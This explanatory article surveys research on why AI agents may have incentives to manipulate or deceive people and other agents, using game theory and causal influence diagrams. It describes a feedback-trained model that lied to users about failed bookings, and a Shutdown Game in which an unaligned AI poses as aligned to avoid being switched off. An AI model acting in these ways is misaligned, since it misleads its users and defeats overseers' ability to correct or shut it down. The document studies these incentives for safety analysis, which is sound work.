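# Incentives for AI agents to manipulate humans and one another

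## What is an incentive to manipulate?

An AI agent has an incentive to manipulate when it gains by changing what a person or another agent believes, wants or does, at that party's expense. The subject draws on game theory, which studies decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices, and on machine learning, in which engineers score a system's behaviour and adjust it toward higher scores. Many of those scores come from people or depend on what people do, so a system may be able to raise its score by influencing them. It may also gain by influencing other AI systems, which now negotiate with one another and check one another's work.

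*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants a ticket, the assistant calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give the assistant a bad rating when it admitted the error. During training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Nobody had instructed it to mislead users, but the rating depended on what they believed about the booking, so the assistant could improve its rating by changing that belief even when it could not make the booking.

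### Agents, rewards and games

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to increase some measure of success, and that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. For example, part of a policy might be "if the tool fails, report the failure". Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that earned more reward. In the booking case, the reward comes from the thumbs-up. Agents often maximise total reward over time, so an action that earns nothing now can still be worthwhile if it leads to a better situation later.

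When the result of one agent's action depends on what another agent does, the two are playing a game. Suppose Maria's scheduling assistant and Omar's must each name a slot for a meeting. If they name different slots, there is no meeting and both score 0. Maria prefers mornings, so her assistant scores 2 for a morning meeting and 1 for an afternoon one. Omar prefers afternoons, so his assistant scores 2 for an afternoon meeting and 1 for a morning one. A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest score it can get, given what the others do. If Omar's assistant is going to name the afternoon, the best response for Maria's is to name it too, because it then scores 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. The assistants are in equilibrium if both name the morning or both name the afternoon.

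Now suppose both assistants are about to choose the afternoon. Maria's assistant cannot gain by switching alone, but it can gain by changing what Omar's assistant expects. If it convinces Omar's assistant that Maria is never free after lunch, which is false, Omar's assistant will correctly reason from that belief that the morning is its best response. Maria's assistant then scores 2 instead of 1, and Omar's scores 1 instead of 2.

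### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Most people would readily call that manipulation, but many cases are less clear. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and finds that they are based on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A case can easily have only some of these.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training or lowers its error score. A recommender system (the program that picks the next video or post) may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, since predictable users are easier to keep watching. But incentives to influence people are often harmless. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises earns its reward by changing what students believe about maths. It would be useless otherwise,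 and the students may well have asked for this. Carroll and colleagues are therefore wary of proposals to count all intentional influence as manipulation.

On this definition, a system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require any claim about machine minds. The intent requirement is meant to exclude accidents. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions more or less at random to find out which are rewarded, and one of those actions could be covert, harmful and well rewarded without being part of any pattern.

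*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a sharper test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would suit it just as well, provided that action were guaranteed to produce the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

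They apply the test to a recommender whose user is equally likely to want comedy or drama. The recommender observes which one the user wants, and receives a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. The user will watch anything that matches the preference and anything addictive. Recommending what the user wants and recommending addictive content therefore both earn 1 every time, so the reward does not favor the helpful policy. If the recommender settles on addictive content, it intends to get the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch anyway, any other content would do just as well. It does not intend any harm the addiction causes, because its reward does not depend on that harm. An agent can therefore intend to influence someone without intending the resulting harm, so asking whether it meant to manipulate is less useful than it sounds.

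The test can also be applied to behaviour alone, but it can mislead. Ward and colleagues instructed the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. In another trial, GPT-4 translated a French recipe for the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the recipe to teach the user. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted the model to what it was translating.

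Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A form that registers people as organ donors unless they opt out raises registrations through inertia, which few of them notice. The designers intend this effect, and it is hard to call harmful, although some would object that it bypasses deliberation. Covertness is hard to measure because people may misunderstand the system that is influencing them, and asking whether they noticed an influence nudges them toward answering yes.

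Harm can differ even when the behaviour is identical. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may serve the person if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if the agent gives it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules. A natural definition of harm compares how the person fares with how they would have fared without the action, but this requires a baseline. If the baseline is the person's initial state, a news recommender that keeps its readers informed counts as harmful because it changes them. If the baseline is a world without the recommender, someone has to decide whether readers would instead have a random feed, a chronological one or a competitor's. The choice of baseline also matters in the scheduling game, where Omar's assistant ends up a point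 worse off than in the afternoon equilibrium but a point better off than with no meeting at all.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Carroll and colleagues use awareness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. When people know that someone is influencing them, the influence is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. Coercion leaves the target's reasoning intact but changes the options. A threat makes every option but one worse, so the target rationally chooses the one that remains. Deception, meaning an attempt to cause a belief that the deceiver takes to be false, is a special case of manipulation. It does not require a false statement, since someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mislead them by reciting true facts about recent crashes.

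Other researchers define manipulation differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat it as persuasion that circumvents a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion supplies evidence that the person can scrutinise. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and personal targeting as marks of manipulation, but does not require all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious, which seems fair.

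Awareness and autonomy are even harder to apply when the target is a program. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by classifying influence by how it enters the target's decision. Persuasion gives the target information, arguments or framings that make it prefer the requested action. Deception gives it false premises. Coercion threatens and inflicts harm. An AI agent can be harmed in a functional sense, whether or not it experiences anything, because it depends on tools, has tasks to complete and may have performance metrics to protect.

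Maria's assistant could use any of these routes. It could truthfully mention that Maria collects her daughter at three, invent a trip abroad, or threaten to file a complaint that would count against Omar's assistant. Because the reward depends only on the slot, each earns the same extra point if Omar's assistant agrees. Unless something else penalises lies and threats, Maria's assistant will tend toward whichever route works with the least effort.

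### From incentive to behaviour

An agent with an incentive to manipulate may not do so. It may have too little data or training to find the manipulative policy, lack the capacity to carry it out, or stop improving once its policy is good enough. The time span of the reward also matters. As Carroll and colleagues point out, no recommender can addict a user with a single recommendation, so a system that optimises over many steps has opportunities that a short-sighted one lacks.

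A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive to influence anyone. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, which includes manipulation in novels, sales pitches and forum posts. Reproducing it lowers a model's prediction error, so the model has an incentive, in the broad sense, to write manipulative sentences. But that error does not depend on what readers then believe or do. Even an untrained system with random settings could in principle produce perfectly manipulative output by luck.

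Attempting to manipulate someone is also different from succeeding. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that manipulation varied with the task rather than being a stable trait of a model, and that merely restating the goal in the prompt had no effect.

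Incentives still deserve attention because designers can change them before any harm occurs. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the booking assistant is consistent with it. After safety training, the model rarely misbehaved at first, and training on the ratings made it misbehave more often.

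### A working definition

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) defines an agent as having a manipulation incentive when it has an incentive to influence a target's action and the influence lowers the target's utility, leaving the target worse off by its own measure. If the influence leaves the target better off, the agent has a cooperation incentive. Causal diagrams make "an incentive to influence" exact. The booking assistant has a manipulation incentive because it gains by influencing the user's rating, and the user ends up without a ticket.

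This definition keeps incentive and harm but drops intent and covertness. An analyst can apply it to a model of the interaction without deciding what a program is aware of or intends. But it includes some things that people wouldn't ordinarily call manipulation and excludes some that they would. Open threats count, although Carroll and colleagues would class them as coercion. So does a strong chess move that forces a losing reply, which nobody would call manipulative. Covert influence that leaves its target no worse off does not count, whereas Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful as a process, whatever its outcome, because it fails to respect the target's deliberation. And when the target is a person, nobody has written down their utility, so the problem with baselines returns.

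### What a second agent adds

Much of this already arises with one AI system and one person. The first difference with several agents is that an agent can behave well toward its own user and still have an incentive to manipulate others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Maria's and Omar's assistants may both be perfectly loyal, and that loyalty gives each a reason to mislead the other. Private information makes this possible, since Omar's assistant cannot see Maria's calendar.

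Counterparts also adapt to each other. If Maria's assistant claims a busy afternoon every week, Omar's may learn to discount the claim, even when it is true. Each agent's best response keeps changing while both learn, and Hammond and colleagues warn that systems adapting to one another can fall into dangerous feedback loops. An agent that can predict how its counterpart learns may also choose its current actions to influence what the counterpart learns.

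Finally, an agent can manipulate one party to influence another. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) describe two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant that has to work out what its human wants from what the human says. One team's assistant can gain by threatening the other team's human. In their example, the threatened human does best to give in and withhold truthful feedback. That human's own assistant has nothing better to learn from, so it ends up pursuing a goal that suits the team that made the threat.

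## How can a causal diagram show that one agent gains by influencing another?

A causal influence diagram shows what an agent's action changes, including in people and other agents, and how those changes affect the agent's reward. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make difficult decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict how a system will behave once engineers have trained it to maximise a given objective. The analyst needs to know what the system can affect and what its designers reward, but not how it works internally, so the analysis can be done before training.

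### Drawing the diagram

Take a recommender that chooses a series of posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. Its diagram has nodes of three types. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, here which posts to show. A utility node stands for what the agent maximises, here clicks. Chance nodes stand for everything else that matters: the user's opinions before seeing the posts, the recommender's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions afterwards. Arrows run from causes to effects:

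- original opinions → model of opinions
- original opinions → later opinions
- model of opinions → posts
- posts → later opinions
- posts → clicks
- later opinions → clicks

The arrow into the decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. The recommender can observe only its model of the user, so no arrow runs directly from the user's original opinions to the posts.

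The diagram contains no numbers yet. To calculate anything, the analyst must add a rule for each chance and utility node, such as one that gives the number of clicks for each combination of posts and opinions. The decision node needs no added rule because the agent's policy serves as its rule. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over everything the agent cannot predict.

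### The instrumental control incentive

Posts can attract clicks whatever the user's opinions are, or they can change those opinions so that the user clicks more. Everitt and colleagues separate these effects with a thought experiment in which the recommender shows its best posts, but the user's later opinions are what they would have been if it had shown something else. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

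In symbols, let X be the later opinions, U the clicks, d an alternative choice of posts, and X_d the opinions that d would have produced. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if every optimal policy has some d for which

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where E stands for the expected value, given what the agent has observed.

Suppose the recommender can show calm posts or outraged ones, and outraged posts always agitate the user. Here are two possible versions of the clicks per ten posts:

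| Posts and user | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts, calm user | 5 | 5 |
| Outraged posts, calm user | 5 | 8 |
| Outraged posts, agitated user | 8 | 8 |

In both versions, the best policy is to show outraged posts, which gets 8 clicks and leaves the user agitated. The middle row shows the hypothetical case that the definition depends on, in which the recommender shows outraged posts but the user stays calm. In version A, the recommender would then get only 5 clicks. It gets the other 3 by agitating the user, so it has an instrumental control incentive over the user's state. In version B, it would still get 8 clicks, so the agitation is a side effect and the recommender has no such incentive, although the user ends up just as agitated.

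The distinction matters when the options change. If the recommender can also show posts that are just as catchy as the outraged ones but don't agitate anyone, it no longer has a reason to prefer the outraged posts in version B, but it still does in version A.

The definition requires only that the influence change the agent's utility, so it also covers influence that lowers it. If outraged posts attracted users but tired them out, the recommender would have an instrumental control incentive over their tiredness, because its utility would be higher if it could keep them from getting tired.

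The agent must also be able to affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. An earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted such cases as incentives, but the instrumental control incentive excludes them. Similarly, a recommender might do better with users who arrive already agitated, but it has no instrumental control incentive over the opinions they arrive with, because its posts cannot change them.

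### What the path test proves

A causal diagram can rule out the incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to a utility node. The recommender's diagram admits one over later opinions because it contains the chain posts → later opinions → clicks. No chain leads from the posts to the original opinions or to the recommender's model of them, so the diagram rules out an incentive to control either.

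A graph "admits" the incentive if at least one set of numbers that fits the graph produces it. If no chain runs from the decision through X to the utility, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so replacing X with X_d makes no difference, whatever the numbers. When there is a chain, Carey and colleagues show how to build a version with the incentive. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable along the chain copies the one before it, and all variables off the chain are 0. The agent's best choice is 1, which earns 1. If X instead took the value that a choice of 0 would have given it, the agent would earn 0.

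If the graph has no such chain, the incentive is ruled out in every version of the system, but a chain shows only that the incentive is possible. Version B, for example, has the same graph as version A but no incentive. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues concede that graphs can overestimate incentives, but suspect that exceptions like version B are rare. They cite a theorem by Meek about ordinary causal graphs: when a graph permits two variables to depend on each other, almost every choice of probabilities makes them do so. They think a similar result probably holds for incentives, but they do not prove one. Even if it holds, many of those incentives could be tiny. A difference between 8 clicks and 7.99 would count, and a graph without numbers does not show which incentives are stronger.

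The test also reveals incentives in systems that look passive. Everitt and colleagues consider a question-answering system that gets a reward when its answers turn out to be correct. People read the answers and act on them, so a causal chain runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. Stuart Armstrong proposes flipping a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system gets no reward, which breaks the link between the world and the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded if its answer proves correct, but nobody reads the answer, so it can't influence the world.

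An agent can have an instrumental control incentive without having an incentive to manipulate. A tutoring program, for example, rightly has a control incentive over what its students believe about maths. A diagram can distinguish teaching from manipulation only if it also includes how the target fares.

### Diagrams with several players

A multi-agent influence diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Koller and Milch introduced these diagrams in 2003 as a compact way to represent and solve games. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues also require the arrows to represent causes, and call the result a causal game.

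The running example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer a job. The worker knows their own temperament, but the system observes only their education, so the diagram has an information link from temperament to the worker's decision but not to the firm's. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

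This game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium. In the first, nobody goes to university, the firm hires everyone, and the worker's average payoff is 5. In the second, everyone goes because the firm hires all graduates and would often reject anyone else, and the worker's average payoff is 3.5. In the third, which is mixed, lazy workers do not go and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four in five of the others, and the worker's average payoff is 4. The graph and payoffs are the same in all three, so they do not determine how much the firm can learn from a degree.

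With several players, the effect of a change also depends on whether the others know about it and adapt. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows this, it learns nothing from a degree and does best to hire everyone, so the worker averages 4.25. If the lottery is secret and the firm carries on as in the mixed case, the worker averages only 3.75. To represent the difference, Hammond and colleagues add a node for each player's policy, with arrows from whatever that policy depends on, including the other players' policies. A change that everyone knows about acts on a policy node and spreads to the other policies, while a secret change acts only on the decision.

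The path test may not hold in games, because its proof covers only one agent making one decision. Hammond and colleagues describe extending it to games as "by no means trivial". One complication is that extra information never hurts a lone decision-maker, who can ignore it, but it can hurt a player whose opponents know that the player has it.

### Incentives to influence, signal and deceive

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) instead defines incentives at a particular Nash equilibrium of a game with a signaller, S, and a target, T.

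S has an incentive to influence a variable if some policy that is not a best response for S would have changed the variable's value, whichever best responses the other players then chose. In this comparison, the other players can adapt to S's policy, like the firm that knows about the lottery.

Agent S has an incentive to signal a fact to agent T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision but would have no such incentive, at any equilibrium, if T could observe the fact directly. The second condition ensures that the influence works only through what T knows about the fact. If S's action also swayed T in some other way, the definition would not apply, because it cannot separate the two effects.

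An agent S has an incentive to deceive another agent T about a fact if S has an incentive to signal that fact and T would act differently after observing it directly, with everyone else's policies unchanged. So no agent can have an incentive to deceive T about something T always observes.

None of these definitions refers to beliefs or intentions, so T's beliefs matter only through their effect on T's actions. Ward defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence T's action, with the added condition that T is harmed.

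### The Shutdown Game

Ward and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a game between an AI, S, and a human overseer, T. The AI's type, V, is 1 if it is aligned with the human's preferences and −1 if it is not, with even odds. The AI knows its type and the human does not. The AI chooses D_S, which is 1 if it helps people and −1 if it does not. The human sees this and chooses D_T, which is 1 to leave the AI on and −1 to shut it down. Their utilities are:

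AI's utility = V × D_S + 10 × D_T

Human's utility = V × D_T

An aligned AI gains 1 point by helping and an unaligned AI gains 1 point by not helping, but staying on is worth ten times as much to either one. The human gains 1 point by leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and loses 1 point by doing the opposite.

Consider first a naive AI that helps if it is aligned and refuses if it is not. The human's best response is to shut down any AI that refuses. Given that response, the AI does better if it always helps:

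| AI's policy | AI's type | What happens | AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Aligned | Helps, stays on | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| Naive | Unaligned | Refuses, human shuts it down | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 |
| Always help | Aligned | Helps, stays on | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| Always help | Unaligned | Helps, stays on | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 |

The naive policy earns the AI and the human an average of 1 point each. Always helping earns the AI an average of 10 points and the human 0. An unaligned AI loses 2 points by helping, but gains 20 by staying on.

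It is a Nash equilibrium for the AI always to help and for the human to shut down only AIs that refuse. The AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision, because the human never shuts it down here but would do so half the time if the AI were naive. A human who could see the AI's type would shut down exactly the unaligned AIs, whatever they did. The AI therefore has an incentive to signal its type, even though its behaviour carries no information about that type, and an incentive to deceive. It also has an incentive to manipulate, because the human's average utility is 0 instead of 1.

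The equilibrium is fragile, however. When every AI helps, the human learns nothing from the help, and the AI is still as likely to be aligned as unaligned. Leaving it on and shutting it down both average 0 for the human, so leaving it on is a best response only because the two options tie. If most AIs are unaligned, it is no longer a best response. For example, if two in three are unaligned, leaving every helpful AI on averages −1/3 for the human, while shutting them all down averages 1/3.

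In one equilibrium at those odds, aligned AIs always help and unaligned AIs help half the time. The human shuts down every AI that refuses and nine in ten of those that help. An unaligned AI then averages −9 whether it helps or not, so it no longer gains by posing as aligned. It earned 9 points at even odds only because enough AIs were aligned for it to pass as one of them.

### Deception as a side effect and by withholding

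The AI in the Shutdown Game conceals its type to stay on. In the SmartVault game, which Ward and colleagues adapt from an example by Paul Christiano, an AI deceives without gaining anything from the human's mistake. A diamond is equally likely to be in a vault or missing. The AI knows which, and the human must guess. The AI earns 1 for an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and nothing for plainly stating whether the diamond is there. The human earns 1 for a correct guess.

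The AI always gives the coordinates, so the human learns nothing from them and averages 0.5. If the AI had spoken plainly, the guess would have followed the truth and the human would have averaged 1, so the AI has an incentive to influence the guess. If the human could look inside the vault, the AI would have no influence over the guess, and the human would always guess correctly. The AI therefore also has incentives to signal and to deceive.

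Yet the AI gets the same utility whether or not the human guesses correctly. In the diagram, no chain of arrows leads from the AI's statement through the guess to the AI's utility, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive over the guess. The two approaches give different results because the influence incentive includes side effects.

In the third game, an AI conceals something it does not know. The AI and a human are part of a nuclear command system. A secret intelligence report predicts either an incoming attack or no attack. The AI has not read the report and decides whether to pass it on to the human. The AI earns 1 if the human does not launch and −1 if the human does. The human earns 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or for not launching when it predicts no attack, and −1 otherwise.

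Suppose the report has a 30% chance of predicting an attack. Without the report, the human holds back and the AI gets 1. With it, the human launches 30% of the time and the AI averages 0.4. The AI therefore withholds the report, and the human averages 0.4 instead of 1. If the chance is 70%, the human launches when the report is withheld, and the AI gets −1. Passing the report on raises the AI's average to −0.4, so the AI passes it on and the human averages 1.

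The two cases have the same graph and payoff rules and differ only in the probability of an attack, yet the AI has an incentive to deceive in one and to be truthful in the other. When it withholds the report, it also has a manipulation incentive, because the definition counts only the target's utility, even though many people outside the game might be glad that the human did not launch.

### When the truth is best for the target

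The human in each of these games does best when the AI is truthful. Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this for two players, S and T. They call S's policy truthful about a fact if T acts as though it had observed the fact under every best response to that policy. If S can affect T's utility only by affecting T's decision, then T gets the most utility it can when S's policy is truthful.

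If S's policy stays the same, observing a fact cannot make T worse off, because T is free to ignore it. A truthful policy leads T to act as it would if it had observed the fact. Since S has no other way to affect T's utility, no other policy can make up for T acting on less information.

The human can be better off with an AI that conceals its type if the AI's help is valuable enough. Suppose that help in the Shutdown Game is worth an extra 3 to the human, whatever the AI's type and whether or not the human then shuts it down. If the AI always helps, which conceals its type, the human averages 0 + 3 = 3. If the AI is naive, the human averages 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, because only half of all AIs help.

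Ward and colleagues state the condition probabilistically, requiring that S's decision carry no further information about T's utility once T's decision is known. Read literally, this condition can fail even in the original Shutdown Game. A naive AI helps only if it is aligned, so anyone who sees that it helped and stayed on also knows that the human chose correctly. The condition works if it is read causally, as requiring every chain of arrows from S's decision to T's utility to pass through T's decision. Ward and colleagues use the diagram this way when they check the condition for the game.

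Truthfulness also gives a simpler test for deception in two-player games. If S has an incentive to signal a fact, it has an incentive to deceive T about that fact exactly when its policy is not truthful. This no longer holds with three or more players, because a policy that is not truthful might mislead T only under responses that the other players don't make at the equilibrium in question.

### How far to trust the diagrams

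These incentives depend on an equilibrium, so a game with many equilibria may not have a single answer. At even odds, the Shutdown Game also has an equilibrium in which no AI ever helps and the human shuts down any that does. The AI again averages 10 and the human 0. This equilibrium seems implausible, because an unaligned AI already earns 11, its highest possible score, so only an aligned AI could gain by helping. A human who realised this would leave a helpful AI on.

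Game theorists have formal rules for discarding implausible equilibria, and Ward and colleagues planned to add some of these rules to their framework. Several equilibria may still remain. Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an incentive appears in all of the remaining equilibria or only some, which is more informative than picking one equilibrium but does not predict which one a pair of trained systems will reach.

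The results also depend on which variables and arrows the analyst draws. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the arrows follow from design choices, so a system's designer will know them. But agents can find causal paths that are missing from the diagram. Their 2019 paper mentions a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward.

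To remove the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. No chain then leads from the posts through the user's later opinions to the reward. Path-specific objectives generalise this idea. But Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose the click model was trained on data from people who had already read a long series of posts. Its predictions would include the effect of their changed opinions, and the recommender could get more reward by choosing the same manipulative posts as before. The redesign would then have failed, even though the new diagram would show no incentive over the user's opinions. One remedy is to train the click model on users who have each seen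 a single post.

All of this assumes that agents choose optimally. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is almost always unrealistic, but defend it as a limit that agents approach as they become more capable. That defence does not cover human targets. In the Shutdown Game's equilibrium, the human knows that every AI helps, so an AI's help does not reassure them. A real overseer may not know this and may treat help as a sign of good intentions. They could then leave helpful AIs on even when most are unaligned, and do worse than the equilibrium predicts.

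The human in that equilibrium also holds no false belief, since they correctly think that the odds are even. The definition counts the AI's failure to reveal its type as deception, and in SmartVault it also counts a failure to communicate that gains the AI nothing. Ward and colleagues regard this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. If a system provably has no incentive to deceive in this sense, that rules out lies, omissions and blocked information, which is valuable where safety is critical. As a description of behaviour, however, the definition puts an unhelpful prediction in the same category as deliberate fraud.

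They suggest two ways to narrow the definition. One is to require only honesty, meaning that the AI accurately signals what it has itself observed. The AI that withholds an unread report would then no longer count as deceptive, but neither would an AI that manipulated its own beliefs so that it could honestly report something false. The other is to count only influence that results from a control incentive. That would exclude SmartVault and keep the Shutdown Game, where the AI's utility depends on the human's decision. Definitions based on belief and intention are closer still to the ordinary meaning of deception, but applying them requires a way to establish what an AI believes.

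## How far can a speaker mislead a listener who knows its motives?

In the Shutdown Game, the human learned nothing from an AI's help because aligned and unaligned AIs both helped. Words are even easier to fake than help. But a listener who knows what a speaker wants can take that into account, which limits how far the speaker can mislead. The limit depends on whether the speaker can say anything it likes once it knows the facts, or must commit to how it will reveal them before learning them.

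### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds no one and cannot be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such messages can carry from an informed speaker to a listener who then acts.

Their standard example can be framed as a budget request. A department's AI assistant knows what share of a fund, x, the department's project needs, and a finance officer decides how much to grant. x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The officer loses (grant − x)² and so wants to grant exactly x. The assistant loses (grant − x − b)², where b is its bias. If b is 0.1, the assistant wants a grant 0.1 larger than the project needs. The officer knows the assistant's bias but not x.

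Honest reporting of exact figures cannot last, because however the officer interprets the figures, the assistant gains by sending the one the officer will read as 0.1 more than it needs. If the officer takes figures at face value, an assistant that needs 0.5 will report 0.6. If the officer responds by subtracting 0.1 from every figure, the assistant will report 0.7.

Vague messages can survive, because a lie then moves the grant too far. Suppose the assistant says only "low" or "high", depending on whether x is below or above some split, t. The officer's best response is to grant the average need for each message, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". An assistant whose need is exactly t must find the two grants equally good, or it would pay to use the wrong message near the split. The grant it wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

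t + b = 1/4 + t/2, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the grants are 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An assistant that needs 0.2 would like 0.3, so it does better to say "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

A third message is impossible at a bias of 0.1. The same halfway condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so the second interval would be more than 0.4 long and the third more than 0.8, which is too much to fit between 0 and 1. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two are impossible, so the assistant communicates nothing.

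Communicating nothing is also an equilibrium at any smaller bias. If the officer ignores every message, the assistant has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they are uninformative, the officer is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling. With a bias of 0.1, the average losses are:

| What the officer learns | Officer's loss | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
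| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact need | 0 | 0.010 |

The officer gets less detail but is not misled on average, since each grant equals the average need across the cases in which that message is sent. The assistant would also do best if the officer learned the exact need. Being free to exaggerate hurts the assistant, because the officer cannot trust it to be precise.

### Bayesian persuasion

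A speaker has more power if it can commit in advance to how it will reveal information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a speaker who makes this choice before learning the facts and cannot then distort or hide the result. The listener knows what the speaker chose and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

In their example, a prosecutor wants the judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

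Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so convicting is a best response. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 100 |
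| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 70 |

The judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The result does not depend on how she breaks the tie. If the investigation implicated 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would still get 59 convictions.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to the 30% she started with. Here they do, because 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor cannot change the average, but he can choose how her beliefs spread around it. Since she will convict at 50%, he gains nothing by making her more certain than that, or by leaving her with some suspicion of people she acquits. He can therefore win convictions in at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases. If she needed to be 90% sure, the maximum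 would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

Commitment makes this possible. A prosecutor who could report anything would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication in their setting gives the speaker a larger gain, so 60% is a ceiling even where commitment is imperfect. They argue that commitment is realistic when, for example, researchers must register a drug trial before running it. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that long interaction can have a similar effect, because the two sides learn each other's strategies.

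### Worse off than what?

Whether the prosecutor harms the judge depends on the baseline. Under his choice, she reaches 30 fewer correct verdicts per 100 cases than she would with a full investigation, but no fewer than she would with none. Under Ward's definition, he therefore has a manipulation incentive if the baseline is a full investigation, but not if it is no investigation.

Outside the courtroom too, a rational listener who knows the speaker's policy can ignore the message, so on average it cannot do worse than if it had received no message. But it can easily do worse than if it knew the truth, as both the judge and the finance officer do.

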